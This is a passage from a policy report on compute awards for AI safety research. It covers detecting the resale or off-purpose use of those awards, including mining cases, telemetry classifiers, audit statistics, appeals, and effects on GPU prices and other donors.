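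Identity checks establish who opened an account but not who uses it later. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, but Qian found that resellers were still operating. The checks can also be an obstacle for honest applicants. An independent safety researcher may have no university to vouch for her, so a programme that wants to reach such people needs an alternative, such as a reference from an established researcher.

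### Matching the bill to the project

Once the award is in use, the programme can compare the provider's bill with the approved plan. Suppose a researcher planned to send 40,000 test prompts to one model, at about 2,000 tokens each including the reply, or 80 million tokens in total. The bill shows 300 million, including 220 million on a model outside the plan. She may have repeated the study on a newer model, worked on another paper or let someone else use her API key. The programme can't tell which from the bill, but it can see which weeks to ask her about.

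Shanghai's city government requires much more detail from companies that want vouchers towards the cost of rented compute. Under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's 2026 notice, they must submit an accountant's audit of their spending, backed by contracts, bank slips and suppliers' statements. The supplier must have no corporate ties to the company. The company also pledges that it used everything it rented for its own AI work, and it must repay the subsidy if inspectors later find a breach.

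For each job, the company lists the type and number of GPUs, the start and end times to the second, and the name of the log file. It brings the logs to the review so that officials can look up any entry. The notice includes a sample form:

| Entry on the sample form | Figure |
|---|---:|
| GPUs rented | 128 |
| Days rented | 90 |
| GPU-days rented | 11,520 |
| GPU-days used, in five jobs | 10,190 |
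| Share used | 88% |

A reviewer can see that 12% of the rented time has no job recorded against it, and can check that concurrent jobs never total more than 128 GPUs.

The commission asks for less detail on its vouchers for the use of AI models. Companies report the number of tokens, what they paid and what they used the model for, but the forms do not require a log of individual requests. Even the detailed job logs show that a job ran but not who wanted the result, so they need to be read alongside a description of the project.

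A safety programme could adopt the job list requirement more easily than the others. Queueing software on academic clusters already records start times, end times and GPU counts, so a lab can export the list in minutes. An accountant's audit might be reasonable for an award of 100,000 GPU-hours, but it would cost more than a $1,000 credit is worth.

### Changes in location, users and requests

Providers can look for patterns that don't show up in any single bill. Anthropic linked fraudulent accounts to each other because they shared payment methods, behaved identically and sent requests at coordinated times. It traced some of them to particular people through request metadata (information about a request other than its content). For a single research award, it is useful to compare the recipient's current use with their own earlier use.

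| Change | Who holds the record | Innocent explanation | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use from a new country | Provider | Travel or a new collaborator | University |
| Many people using one key | Provider, in part | A study with outside participants | University's ethics office |
| Sudden jump in spending | Provider | The main experiment has started | Recipient's job logs |
| New model or type of request | Provider | Early results changed the plan | Funder, if she reported the change |

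A large number of users on one API key is weak evidence of resale, because OpenAI's ordinary contract lets customers build its models into applications and offer those applications to other people. A safety lab might legitimately recruit 500 volunteers to try to manipulate a chatbot, with all their messages passing through one key.

Safety research can look suspicious in other ways too. Anthropic describes huge numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow ability as a hallmark of attempts to copy its models, but a researcher testing how often a model lies may legitimately send thousands of nearly identical prompts. OpenAI tells safety researchers how to appeal if they think it has suspended them by mistake. A programme could prevent some of these mistakes by giving the provider a short description of each approved project, with the expected volume and dates, before work starts.

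Reading the prompts would resolve many doubtful cases. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) for safety researchers testing unreleased models limited use to safety research, forbade sharing access, and allowed the company to review prompts and replies to enforce these rules. But a researcher looking for faults in a company's model may not want that company to read her work before she publishes it. A first check needs only dates, volumes and model names, which are less intrusive. If doubts remain, an independent reviewer, rather than the company, could read a few prompts.

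The funder needs permission to see any of this, and a recipient has little reason to give it once a suspicion has arisen. The award agreement should therefore ask recipients to let the provider share specified records with the programme, and should say how long the programme will keep them.

### Sales listings and evidence of results

Monitoring public listings requires no access to anyone's account, but it misses private sales. A programme can compare the provider, amount and expiry date in an advertisement with those of its own awards. For example, the $10,000 of OpenAI credits that Lenhard saw could not have been a single award from OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which gives at most $1,000. If the details match, the programme should question the recipient rather than penalise them, since many other people may hold the same kind of credit.

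Resellers find it harder to supply evidence of results. Shanghai's commission asks companies to describe each task and what it achieved. A safety programme could ask for the code, a sample of the model's replies and the job logs, which a researcher has long before finishing a paper. A failed experiment should also produce these records, so the programme can require them while still accepting disappointing findings. The university may hold copies if the work ran on its systems.

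The programme should set the deadline for this material in the award agreement and ask every recipient for the same things. If it asks only the recipients it suspects, they will feel accused, and it will have no normal replies to compare theirs with.

### OpenAI's terms for researchers

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has several safeguards. The *Researcher Access Program FAQ* requires individual applicants to have a current affiliation with a university or other research organisation, though nonprofits can also apply. The *Researcher Access Program application* asks for the research question and how the applicant plans to use OpenAI's models, which gives the company a plan to compare with later use.

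OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, updated on 1 January 2026, cover both free and purchased credits and bar recipients from selling, giving away or trading them. OpenAI can cancel the credits or close the account if it has evidence that someone tried to do so. Because the ban includes gifts, a researcher who finishes early can't pass $400 of unused credit to a colleague on another safety project, even though safety research would benefit.

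Recipients do not always know what a ban on resale covers. In *Can we resell services that is covered with AWS Activate credits*, a discussion on a support forum for Amazon's cloud, one participant read the terms as prohibiting the sale of credits but found nothing about selling services paid for with credits. Another thought that selling such services was typically forbidden too. A compute programme can avoid this confusion by listing in its agreement what recipients may share and with whom.

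### What safeguards cost honest researchers

Named accounts make every user visible, but teams change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* provides seats for one researcher and up to two collaborators. If a lab of six shares three logins, its records start to look like a reseller's. Personal logins also suit chat better than experiments, because sending thousands of prompts requires an API key. A separate key for each person and project, with a spending limit, keeps most of the benefit of named accounts and caps the loss if someone steals a key.

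Expiry dates limit how long unused credits can be sold. They can also encourage a sale, because a holder who does not expect to use the credits in time has reason to accept almost any price. One of the forum posts that Lenhard found gave the expiry date in its title. OpenAI gives research credits that last a year and does not extend or renew them, so they may expire before a researcher whose ethics approval arrives late can use them. A programme could instead take back unused credits without penalty and reissue them when the study is ready, which would give the recipient a better option than selling them.

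Releasing an award in stages limits how much a recipient can sell before the programme notices. If a $10,000 credit arrives in four parts of $2,500, and the programme briefly checks how the recipient used each part before releasing the next, no more than $2,500 is at risk at a time. But a lab could not start a $6,000 training run with the first instalment. OpenAI also says on its application page that new credits take four to six weeks to arrive. If every later instalment took as long, a researcher would wait another 12 to 18 weeks in total. The programme should therefore match the stages to the experiments, with a small first release for trial runs and the rest when the main run is ready.

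Reimbursing researchers after they use compute leaves no unspent balance to resell. In Shanghai, companies pay their suppliers first and then claim the subsidy, with bank slips as proof. At the earlier price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the 128 GPUs on the sample form would cost about $691,000 for 90 days, which a company may be able to advance but a university lab usually can't. The researchers with the least money would drop out first, and their awards are likely to displace the least compute that they would have bought anyway.

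The programme can avoid this by having the provider send it an itemised bill each month for approved accounts. The lab then pays nothing up front, and the programme sees the spending while there is still time to ask about it.

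## Detecting off-purpose use and estimating its extent

A recipient can misuse an award without selling any of it, by running unapproved work herself. She is still signing in from her usual place, so most warning signs of resale are missing. The evidence has to come from the jobs she ran and the research they produced.

Off-purpose use ranges from plain abuse to honest disagreement about what safety research is:

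| Off-purpose use | Example | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated work | Mining cryptocurrency, or a consulting job | GPU measurements, network traffic and job logs |
| Other research by the same lab | A biology paper, or a second safety study that nobody approved | Code and papers, compared with the approved plan |
| Work labelled as safety that mainly improves general capabilities | Teaching a model more facts and reporting its fewer mistakes as a safety gain | Expert review of plans, code and results |

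A lab that switches to a second safety study without permission has broken its agreement but is still doing safety research. Evaluators should therefore record those hours separately from hours spent on cryptocurrency mining, although both count as diversion.

### The CAIS cluster's rules

CAIS lets researchers use its cluster only for safety projects that its staff have approved in advance. A group that wants to start another project has to apply again, even if the new project is also about safety. Anyone who works outside the approved research directions faces temporary or permanent suspension.

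CAIS reviews projects around early February, June and October, just after the deadlines of major AI conferences. Lead investigators must send a research update each time to keep their access, and staff consider a group's earlier output before extending its project. This schedule suits researchers but leaves four months between reviews. A group that ran eight GPUs on unapproved work for 120 days would use 23,040 GPU-hours, worth $57,600 at $2.50 an hour, without reaching any cap.

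CAIS lowers a group's queue priority as its use rises relative to other groups, and everyone on a project shares the same priority. If one member mines cryptocurrency, the others wait longer for their own jobs to run, so they have some reason to notice the misuse.

The rule against capabilities work is harder to apply. CAIS defines general capabilities as things such as a model's accuracy on typical tasks and its reasoning on typical problems. It excludes work that improves them, including work that makes models safer only by making them more capable. Staff may consider topics outside their usual list if the applicant can justify the effect on safety, so the boundary depends partly on staff judgement.

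### Known cases of mining

The closest precedent for a compute programme is a case in *OIG SAR 50* (2014), a report by NSF's inspector general. A researcher used over $150,000 of NSF-supported computing at two universities to mine bitcoin, which means running calculations that earn new units of the cryptocurrency. The bitcoins he mined were worth between $8,000 and $10,000. He said he was testing the machines, but neither university had authorised any tests. Both noted that he had connected remotely and might have tried to hide his activities. He reached one supercomputer through a mirror site in Europe. He lost access to every NSF-funded supercomputer, and NSF suspended him government-wide.

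Investigators did not find enough evidence to establish criminal intent, but NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014* (2014) recommended that NSF debar the researcher for three years and recover the cost of the computing. An auction of the bitcoins later returned almost $820,000 to NSF, according to NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018). That was more than five times the cost of the computing, but only because the price of bitcoin had risen sharply, and other researchers had still lost the use of the machines.

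In February 2014, Harvard withdrew a user's access to its research computers. *Harvard supercomputer exploited to mine Dogecoin* (Nextgov, 2014) reports that this person had used a university cluster to enter a mining contest. *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (Australian Federal Police, 2020) describes a later case, in which a contractor at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, received a 15-month sentence to serve in the community, with 300 hours of unpaid work. The largest sums come from commercial clouds. *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York) describes how Charles Parks defrauded two providers of computing services and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

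| Case | Cost of the computing | Value mined at the time | Mined per $1 of computing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NSF-funded supercomputers | Over $150,000 | $8,000–$10,000 | 5–7 cents |
| CSIRO | At least A$76,000 | About A$9,400 | About 12 cents |
| Parks | Over $3.5 million | Nearly $1 million | Under 29 cents |

Cryptocurrency mining is profitable for someone who pays nothing for the compute, even if it earns only 5 cents per dollar of compute. A recipient with transferable credits would often make more by selling them for 20 to 60 cents on the dollar. An account on a shared cluster has no balance to sell, so mining may be the easier way to make money from it.

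None of these cases involved a safety programme, and they don't show how common mining is, because they include only miners who were caught. CSIRO called the police after it found that its systems were seriously impaired. A miner who used two GPUs on a large cluster might not have slowed anything down.

If a mining job runs on a recipient's account, someone else may have started it. Cybernews' *Canadian hackers accused of hijacking university computers to mine cryptocurrency* reports that a US grand jury indicted two men for allegedly stealing login details and mining on university computers between 2016 and 2019. The job may also be legitimate. University of Michigan's *Cryptocurrency Mining* prohibits mining on university equipment except for faculty-approved research and coursework.

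### What job records reveal

A cluster's queueing software records each job's running time, GPU count and name, but the user chooses the name. In the sample script in CAIS's documentation, the job name is "Example".

Program names are not much better. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) explains that users can change these names at will, and that a Python job appears under the name of the software that runs Python code. Most AI research uses Python, so a test for deception and a model of protein folding could look the same in the log. Similarly, data on processors, memory and network traffic could show staff at Clemson University that their supercomputer was working hard but not why, according to EdScoop's *How Clemson keeps cryptominers off its supercomputer*.

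Jakobsche and colleagues' system, SIREN, identifies programs by their contents instead. It divides a program file into chunks, converts each chunk into a short code, and joins the codes into a fingerprint. A small change to the program changes only part of the fingerprint, so software can score the similarity of two programs from 0 (nothing in common) to 100 (effectively identical). For Python jobs, SIREN fingerprints the user's script and lists the software packages it loads. The team tested SIREN on LUMI, a European supercomputer, where 12 volunteers ran 13,448 jobs in about three months.

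A compute programme could fingerprint the scripts from an approved project and score later jobs by how closely they resemble those scripts. A low score would be a reason to ask about the job, but not proof of off-purpose use, since researchers rewrite their code all the time. A high score would not rule out off-purpose use, because a lab can run the same training script on different data to produce a model for an entirely different purpose.

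### How software recognises workloads

GPUs also measure their own power draw, temperature and memory use. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) compared several workloads on a single NVIDIA L40S GPU. A program that imitated AI training drew 348.9 watts, while one that imitated mining drew 87.2 watts, about twice the idle draw. A real miner that worked the chip harder could produce quite different readings, so 87 watts is not a reliable sign of mining.

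Classification software is trained on many such recordings, each labelled with the work that produced it. A common method is a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree classifies a recording through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether average power exceeds a certain level or whether it rises and falls at regular intervals. The most common result across the trees becomes the final classification. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) applied this method to the electricity used by a whole rack of computers, and flagged jobs that did not behave like any program in the training data.

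Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine GPU counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU. These included 867 AI training runs, 352 inference runs (running a trained model) and 36 cryptocurrency mining runs. Their random forest classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy using 30 seconds of readings. It correctly identified 98.9% of training and misclassified 3.06% of other work as training. They never tested the classifier on a run that had been used to fit it.

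This classifier detects only whether a GPU is training a model. It labels both cryptocurrency mining and inference "not training", so it can't distinguish mining from a researcher's tests for dangerous behaviour, which use inference. It would be useful for detecting training by a project approved only for such tests.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, separated training, inference and non-AI work. They clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200, a recent NVIDIA GPU, and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. The software was 97% accurate on language models it had not been trained on. Training was recognisable because its heavier calculations regularly pause while the model's parameters are updated, which changes the power draw. The three-way split suits a safety programme better,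 because almost all of its GPU time should go to training or inference. But the team tested only one GPU, and attaching a probe requires physical access to the machine. Both this study and Rahman and Tajdari's found that deliberate disguise can make training harder to detect.

Network traffic offers a more specific sign of mining, because many miners work in pools and exchange messages with the pool's server. *CryptoCatch* (2026) looks for traffic with that pattern and scores 0.99 on F1, which combines the share of mining caught with the share of alarms that are correct. It then contacts the suspected server to check whether it responds like a mining pool. This check brought the false positive rate below 5%, compared with an industry average of around 30%.

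A classifier that scores well in tests may do worse in real use. Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, tested six kinds of classifier on two stand-in datasets of network attacks, because they knew of no public dataset of cryptocurrency mining in the cloud. On one dataset, accuracy was above 99.5% when the test attacks resembled those in training, but 77–80% when some were of new types. In the other, the attacks were grouped in time, so a classifier could score well using the timestamp alone. When they removed the timestamp, one classifier's F1 score for attacks fell from 0.999 to 0.90. A compute programme should therefore test any classifier on its own cluster, using jobs from labs that were not in the training data.

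### Deciding whether a training run serves safety

Suppose two labs each spend 2,000 GPU-hours retraining the same open model. One trains it to reply "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer, and the other trains it to solve harder mathematics problems. Both labs run examples through the model, compare its replies with better ones and adjust its parameters, so their power draw, memory use and running time could be nearly identical. GPU counters don't record the training examples or the research question, which are where the two projects differ.

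Experts who read the approved plan, the code and the training examples may still be unable to tell whether the compute was used for safety research. For example, a lab could teach a model more facts, show that it makes fewer false claims as a result, and describe this as research on honesty. CAIS's rules exclude such work because the safety gain comes from greater general capability.

Reviewers can ask the lab to report an ordinary test of ability alongside its safety test. Suppose the original model answers 70% of questions correctly and makes false claims on the other 30%. If false claims fall to 15% while correct answers stay at 70%, the model has learned to say "I don't know" to half the questions it would have got wrong. If false claims fall to 25% because correct answers have risen to 75%, greater knowledge explains the whole improvement. This comparison does not suit every project,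 because a study of how a model works internally may change neither figure, and a failed safety experiment can improve ability by accident.

Papers help reveal work on unapproved topics. CAIS asks researchers to acknowledge the cluster in their papers, so staff can compare the papers that mention it with the approved projects. Staff can also check whether the experiments in a paper account for the hours in the job log, though authors often leave experiments out. Papers usually appear too late to stop a project that has moved away from its approved topic, so staff could also look at the code and the largest jobs at each review.

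Experts will disagree about some projects, and an evaluator should report how much. Two reviewers could judge the same projects independently. Suppose the projects used 10,000 GPU-hours, and both reviewers accept 8,000 as safety research, both reject 500, and they disagree about 1,500. The share that was not safety research is then between 5% and 20%. A third reviewer could settle individual cases, but the range shows how much the estimate depends on what reviewers count as safety research.

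Not all of that share is diversion. If a lab followed a plan that staff had approved, it used the compute as agreed, even if a later reviewer thinks the work mainly improved capabilities. Evaluators should list those hours separately as approval mistakes, and judge diversion by the definition of safety research that applied when the lab got its award.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose 20 of a programme's 1,000 projects divert compute. A test catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest:

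| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Projects that divert compute | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Projects that do not | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged projects, or 27%, have diverted any compute. The test is fairly accurate, but honest projects outnumber dishonest ones 49 to 1, so a small error rate among the honest projects produces most of the flags. Chakravorty and Elsayed measured the same effect on a dataset in which about 3% of events were attacks. Most of their classifiers caught 96.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless events, but about 57% of the events they flagged were harmless.

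A second check on the flagged projects can remove most of the false alarms. If it also catches 90% of diversion and wrongly flags 5% of compliant projects, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first test, it would flag about 16 of the 18 real cases and 2 or 3 of the 49 false alarms. About 87% of the remaining alarms would be real. The two checks need to use different evidence, such as GPU readings followed by a look at the code, because otherwise they may make the same mistakes.

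An evaluator who wants to know how common diversion is should not use the 6.7% of projects that the test flagged. That share includes the false alarms and leaves out the missed cases. If the test's error rates are known, this formula corrects for both:

true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct figure of 2%.

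When diversion is rare, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the assumed false alarm rate. At an assumed rate of 4%, the same 67 flags would imply that 3.1% of projects divert compute. At 6% they would imply 0.8%, and at 7% the estimate would be negative. To know a 5% false alarm rate to within one percentage point, the evaluator would have to test about 1,800 projects known to be honest. Even if the error rates were known exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by chance, so the estimate of 2% has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 3.6%. The test is therefore more useful for choosing which projects to examine than for measuring diversion.

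### Random audits

An evaluator can estimate how many projects divert compute by thoroughly auditing a random sample. Suppose the evaluator audits 60 projects in a large programme and finds no diversion. If 5% of all projects were diverting compute, the chance of drawing 60 with no diversion would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The evaluator can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. When the audits find no diversion, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of audits.

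The result does not show that diversion is absent, because 60 audits would still find nothing about 30% of the time if the true rate were 2%, as in the earlier example. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 clean audits. In a small programme, the same number of audits gives a lower limit because it covers a larger share of the projects. If a programme has only 100 projects and audits 60 without finding diversion, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most 3 of the 100 are diverting compute.

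These limits assume that an audit catches every case of off-purpose use. That may be nearly true of mining if auditors can see the code and the network traffic, but they could easily miss a project that has drifted into capabilities work. If audits catch only half the cases, 60 clean audits give an upper limit of about 10% instead of 5%. The programme can test its auditors by including a few projects that it knows have used their compute off-purpose.

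Random audits must stay separate from audits prompted by an alarm. The latter find far more diversion because they cover only projects that the test flagged as suspicious. Auditing all 67 flagged projects would uncover the 18 real cases among them, but not the two that the test missed.

An additionality estimate needs the diverted share of GPU-hours, not of projects. Auditors can measure this by drawing individual GPU-hours at random from the job log and asking what each was for. In the earlier account, labs used 95,000 of the 100,000 hours awarded. If 25 of 300 sampled hours were off-purpose, the estimate would be about 7,900 diverted hours, with a 95% interval of roughly 4,900 to 10,900.

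### Privacy, confidentiality and appeals

The programme should check the least intrusive records first, as with suspected resale. Rahman and Tajdari's counters do not reveal a lab's code, training data or model parameters. Jakobsche and colleagues' fingerprints do not reveal a program's contents either, though they can show that two people are running similar software. Job logs show when a named person works, which makes them personal data under European and British law. The programme should delete detailed readings once it has finished its checks.

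Expert review exposes much more of a lab's work. The people best able to judge a safety project often work on the same problem and could benefit from its unpublished ideas. Some safety code, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, is also dangerous to circulate. Reviewers should declare any competing work, sign a confidentiality agreement and read sensitive code on the lab's own machines. The lab should be able to object to a particular reviewer, but not to choose its own reviewers.

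If the programme in the example suspended every flagged project before asking any questions, it would stop 18 that were diverting compute and 49 that were not. But it should immediately stop any jobs where there is evidence of active mining, because the cost rises by the hour and the account may have been stolen. It can secure the account and leave the researcher's other jobs running while it investigates.

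NSF handled its mining case in similar stages. It suspended the researcher during the investigation, and the inspector general recommended the longer ban only afterwards. That recommendation did not require proof of a crime. A compute programme can likewise recover misused hours without showing that anyone meant to cheat. It should require stronger evidence for a permanent ban, because that could end a safety researcher's ability to run large experiments.

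CAIS's published rules allow for suspension but don't describe an appeals process. A programme could set one out briefly in its award agreement. The researcher would see the records behind the allegation and have two weeks to respond. Someone who took no part in the original decision would then rule on the appeal. If the dispute is over whether work counts as safety research, that person needs expertise in the field and a copy of the plan that staff approved. If the appeal succeeds, the programme should restore the lost hours and extend the project by the length of the suspension. Even then, a lab that loses three weeks just before a conference deadline may have to wait months for the next one.

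## From recipients to the whole field: a combined estimate

A lottery can show that winning labs ran more safety experiments than losing ones, and an audit can subtract the hours that winners spent on other things. Both cover only the programme's own applicants, so they can miss wider displacement. This occurs when an award pushes another safety group down a queue, or leads a donor to spend its money elsewhere, so that the field gains less than the recipients do.

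### One award, another researcher's wait

On a full cluster, every hour given to one group is taken from another. Boudou and McKeon found that when XSEDE cut awards to fit the capacity of its machines, projects that got a smaller share of their recommended hours published fewer papers. Compute can therefore matter a great deal to each project even when a larger award to one of them doesn't increase the total number of papers.

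When a programme reserves time on a full cluster, the loss to safety research depends on who else uses that cluster. Suppose it reserves 200,000 GPU-hours a year for new safety labs. If 5% of the work this displaces was safety research, the field loses 10,000 hours, for a net gain of 190,000. On a cluster that serves only safety researchers, such as CAIS's, all the displaced work would be safety research, so the field would gain only the hours that the displaced groups managed to rent elsewhere. Paying for such a cluster adds compute to the field, but admitting another group once it is full mostly moves compute from some safety researchers to others.

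Researchers on a busy cluster usually wait rather than go without, so a job that runs three days late should not count as lost. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average wait is u ÷ (1 − u) times the average job length, where u is the share of time the machine is busy. The wait is 1.5 job lengths at 60%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Waits on a cluster with hundreds of GPUs are much shorter, but they also climb steeply as it fills. An evaluator can compare waiting times and completed hours for users outside the programme before and after the new awards start, then ask the people who waited longest whether they cancelled anything.

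Crowding also distorts an estimate from a lottery if the losers use the same machine as the winners. If winners' jobs reduce each loser's use by 100 hours a year, the average gap between the groups overstates the winners' gain by 100 hours. Comparing the losers with similar labs on a cluster the programme doesn't affect would help to detect this.

### GPU supply and rental prices

A year after Colette Kress told investors that cloud providers had sold out of GPUs, rents were much higher. Between January and October 2026, they rose by 160% for the H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the A100 cost more than in January. In November, Kress said that customers renewing multiyear rentals of H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals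 Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026).

Then the market loosened. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, found that contract prices for two recent products, the B300 and GB300, fell 10% that month, the first monthly fall for many of those contracts. New US export rules are one cause. Asian data centres that had rented chips to Chinese companies now offer the spare capacity to American customers, according to newmoney's *Τα data centers της Ασίας στρέφονται στην αμερικανική αγορά*. The article cites an index on which the B300 fell from $7.72 an hour to $7.19, still far above the $4.55 of a year earlier.

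How far prices have fallen is unclear. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports that some AI companies are reselling capacity they regret renting, but also that three firms tracking GPU rental prices found them relatively stable. Those firms get most of their data from specialist GPU clouds, and prices at the largest cloud companies may have moved differently that month.

Safety labs probably benefit more than big AI developers do. In the exchange IBTimes UK covered, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX operates large AI clusters, said prices were falling for blocks of under about 5,000 GPUs where network speed matters little. He said prices were rising for large, well-connected blocks. Few safety projects need close to 5,000 GPUs.

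The relief may not last. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), an industry analyst blames slow supply on shortages of electricity, grid connections, memory and chip-making capacity. The New Indian Express's *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027, and that smaller buyers have less bargaining power.

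The worked examples use $2.50 an hour, which is now slightly low for an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for transactions in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. An evaluator who uses the advertised rate one year and the transaction rate the next will record a fall in value even if prices have not changed. On 1 December S&P Global Energy launched daily reference prices for four NVIDIA GPUs, with separate figures for interruptible machines. A programme could choose one of these series at the start and use it throughout.

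### When a subsidy raises prices

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) is the classic study of a subsidy absorbed by prices, in this case salaries. Most R&D spending is pay, and the number of scientists barely responds to higher salaries in the short run. When the US government spent more on research, much of the money therefore raised the pay of people already doing it. Goolsbee found the clearest rises among physicists and aeronautical engineers, who did a lot of defence work. Mining and civil engineers, who did little, saw no such increase, according to the article *rerouting the pork barrel*.

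Conventional estimates of the effect of R&D policy may therefore be 30 to 50% too high, because they include higher pay as if it were more research. If so, an estimated $1 million of extra R&D is actually about $670,000 to $770,000. Wage costs also rise for employers outside the programme, such as the computer manufacturer in Goolsbee's example, which employs electrical engineers but receives no federal funding.

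Counting GPU-hours instead of dollars avoids that inflated figure. If GPU rental prices rise by 35% and a lab's compute bill rises by the same proportion, the lab is using no more compute than before. But counting only recipients' hours still leaves out the labs that rented fewer GPUs because of the higher price.

A standard formula gives the share of a programme's extra demand that comes out of other buyers' use:

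share taken from other buyers = d ÷ (d + s)

Here d is the price elasticity of demand, written as a positive number, and s is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by 1%. If both are 1, half of the extra hours come from other buyers and half from new supply. If providers can't add any GPUs, s is zero and all the extra hours come from other buyers. When servers are idle, as some were in November, providers can meet the demand with hardly any rise in price, and the share taken from other buyers is close to zero.

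The formula does not include the size of the programme. A $5 million programme is tiny next to the $107.6 billion in revenue that NVIDIA's data centre business made in one quarter, and its effect on the price would be too small to measure. But the hours lost across all buyers worldwide could still add up to half the hours the programme added.

Very few of those buyers work on safety, though. Suppose recipients use 1.1 million extra GPU-hours, other buyers use 550,000 fewer as a result, and safety researchers account for 0.5% of that reduction. Safety research then loses 2,750 hours, or 0.25% of what it gained. A government considering the whole economy would care about the other 547,250. The price effect is nearly irrelevant to a safety funder, unless the programme uses something only safety labs compete for, such as one provider's quota of discounted research time.

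Engineers who can run safety experiments are much scarcer than GPUs, and they take longer to train than GPUs take to make. Goolsbee's result therefore applies more strongly to a programme that pays salaries than to one that gives away compute.

### When other funders give less

Donors can also offset part of a programme's effect without changing the supply of GPUs. In February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, AISI's international fund. Business Today reports that this brought the fund to over £27 million, or $34 million, so OpenAI's share was a little over a fifth. OpenAI said its money would not affect how the fund chose projects but would let it support more of those that had passed review.

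At the fund's average award of about $570,000, $7.5 million pays for 13 projects. The field gained all 13 only if nobody else gave less as a result. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists twelve other backers besides Microsoft, including Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and two British research funders. Suppose two of them had each planned to add another $1 million but decided the fund no longer needed it. If they spent the $2 million on something other than safety, the field gained $5.5 million and wider displacement was 27%. If they gave it to other safety researchers, the field gained the full $7.5 million. The Alignment Project's accounts would be the same in both cases.

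The total can't show whether OpenAI's gift changed what other donors gave, because it records only what they gave. An evaluator would need to compare their payments with their written commitments from before OpenAI's talks with AISI began. Each donor's total spending on safety, before and after, would show whether money withheld from this fund went to another. No public evidence connects OpenAI's gift with AISI's doubts about running a similar programme this year, but an evaluator should also ask whether outside money made it easier for AISI to hold back its own.

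The ranked list of proposals would show how many the fund could have supported without OpenAI's gift. If it had money for 47 and supported 60, OpenAI's description of the gift is accurate, at least for that round. Donors can also respond by giving more. Microsoft's support became public at the same time as OpenAI's, and a foundation that is new to the subject may prefer to join a fund that large companies already back. The evaluator should therefore allow the figure for this channel to be negative.

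### Gains beyond the recipients

Awards can help researchers who don't receive one. Suppose a subsidised lab uses 20,000 GPU-hours to train a set of deliberately deceptive models and publishes them. Forty groups download the models, but only three would have trained their own. The release saves those three groups 20,000 GPU-hours each, or 60,000 in total. Counting all forty downloads would overstate the saving at 800,000. Safety research gains at most 60,000 GPU-hours of compute, since the three groups may spend the money they saved on salaries or on research in other subjects.

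The other 37 groups may have gained more. Without the models they would not have studied deception at all, so a count of GPU-hours saved puts their gain at zero. A short survey of users could include a question about what they would have done without the release, with the same answer options as the survey of recipients.

Training is harder to track because people move. A doctoral student who learns to run large experiments on free compute may take that skill to another safety group, or to a company that makes advertising software. If compute is awarded by lottery, the evaluator can keep in touch with all the entrants and compare winners with losers. If 30 of 100 winners who were new to safety are still working on it two years later, compared with 22 of 100 such losers, the estimate is that the awards kept about eight more people in the field, though with groups that small the gap could easily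 be chance. There is some reason to expect moves into safety, because Boudou and McKeon found that when projects got more of the compute they needed, their most exploratory papers took up more topics that were new to the researchers.

When a programme allocates compute by lottery, code published by the winners also helps the applicants who lost, which narrows the gap between the two groups. The more useful the programme's output is to others, the more a trial comparing the groups will understate its benefits. Gains such as published code and trained researchers should be reported alongside the estimate of additional GPU-hours, not added to it, because nobody has a sound rate for converting them into GPU time.

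### An estimate for a $5 million programme

A hypothetical programme spends $5 million on 200 awards of 10,000 GPU-hours each, which is 2 million GPU-hours at $2.50 per hour. It chooses the winners by lottery and also tracks the applicants who lose. For each GPU-hour awarded, winners use 0.55 more GPU-hours than losers, with a range of 0.35 to 0.75. Auditors find that recipients diverted 4% of the awarded hours, all of which are included in that extra use.

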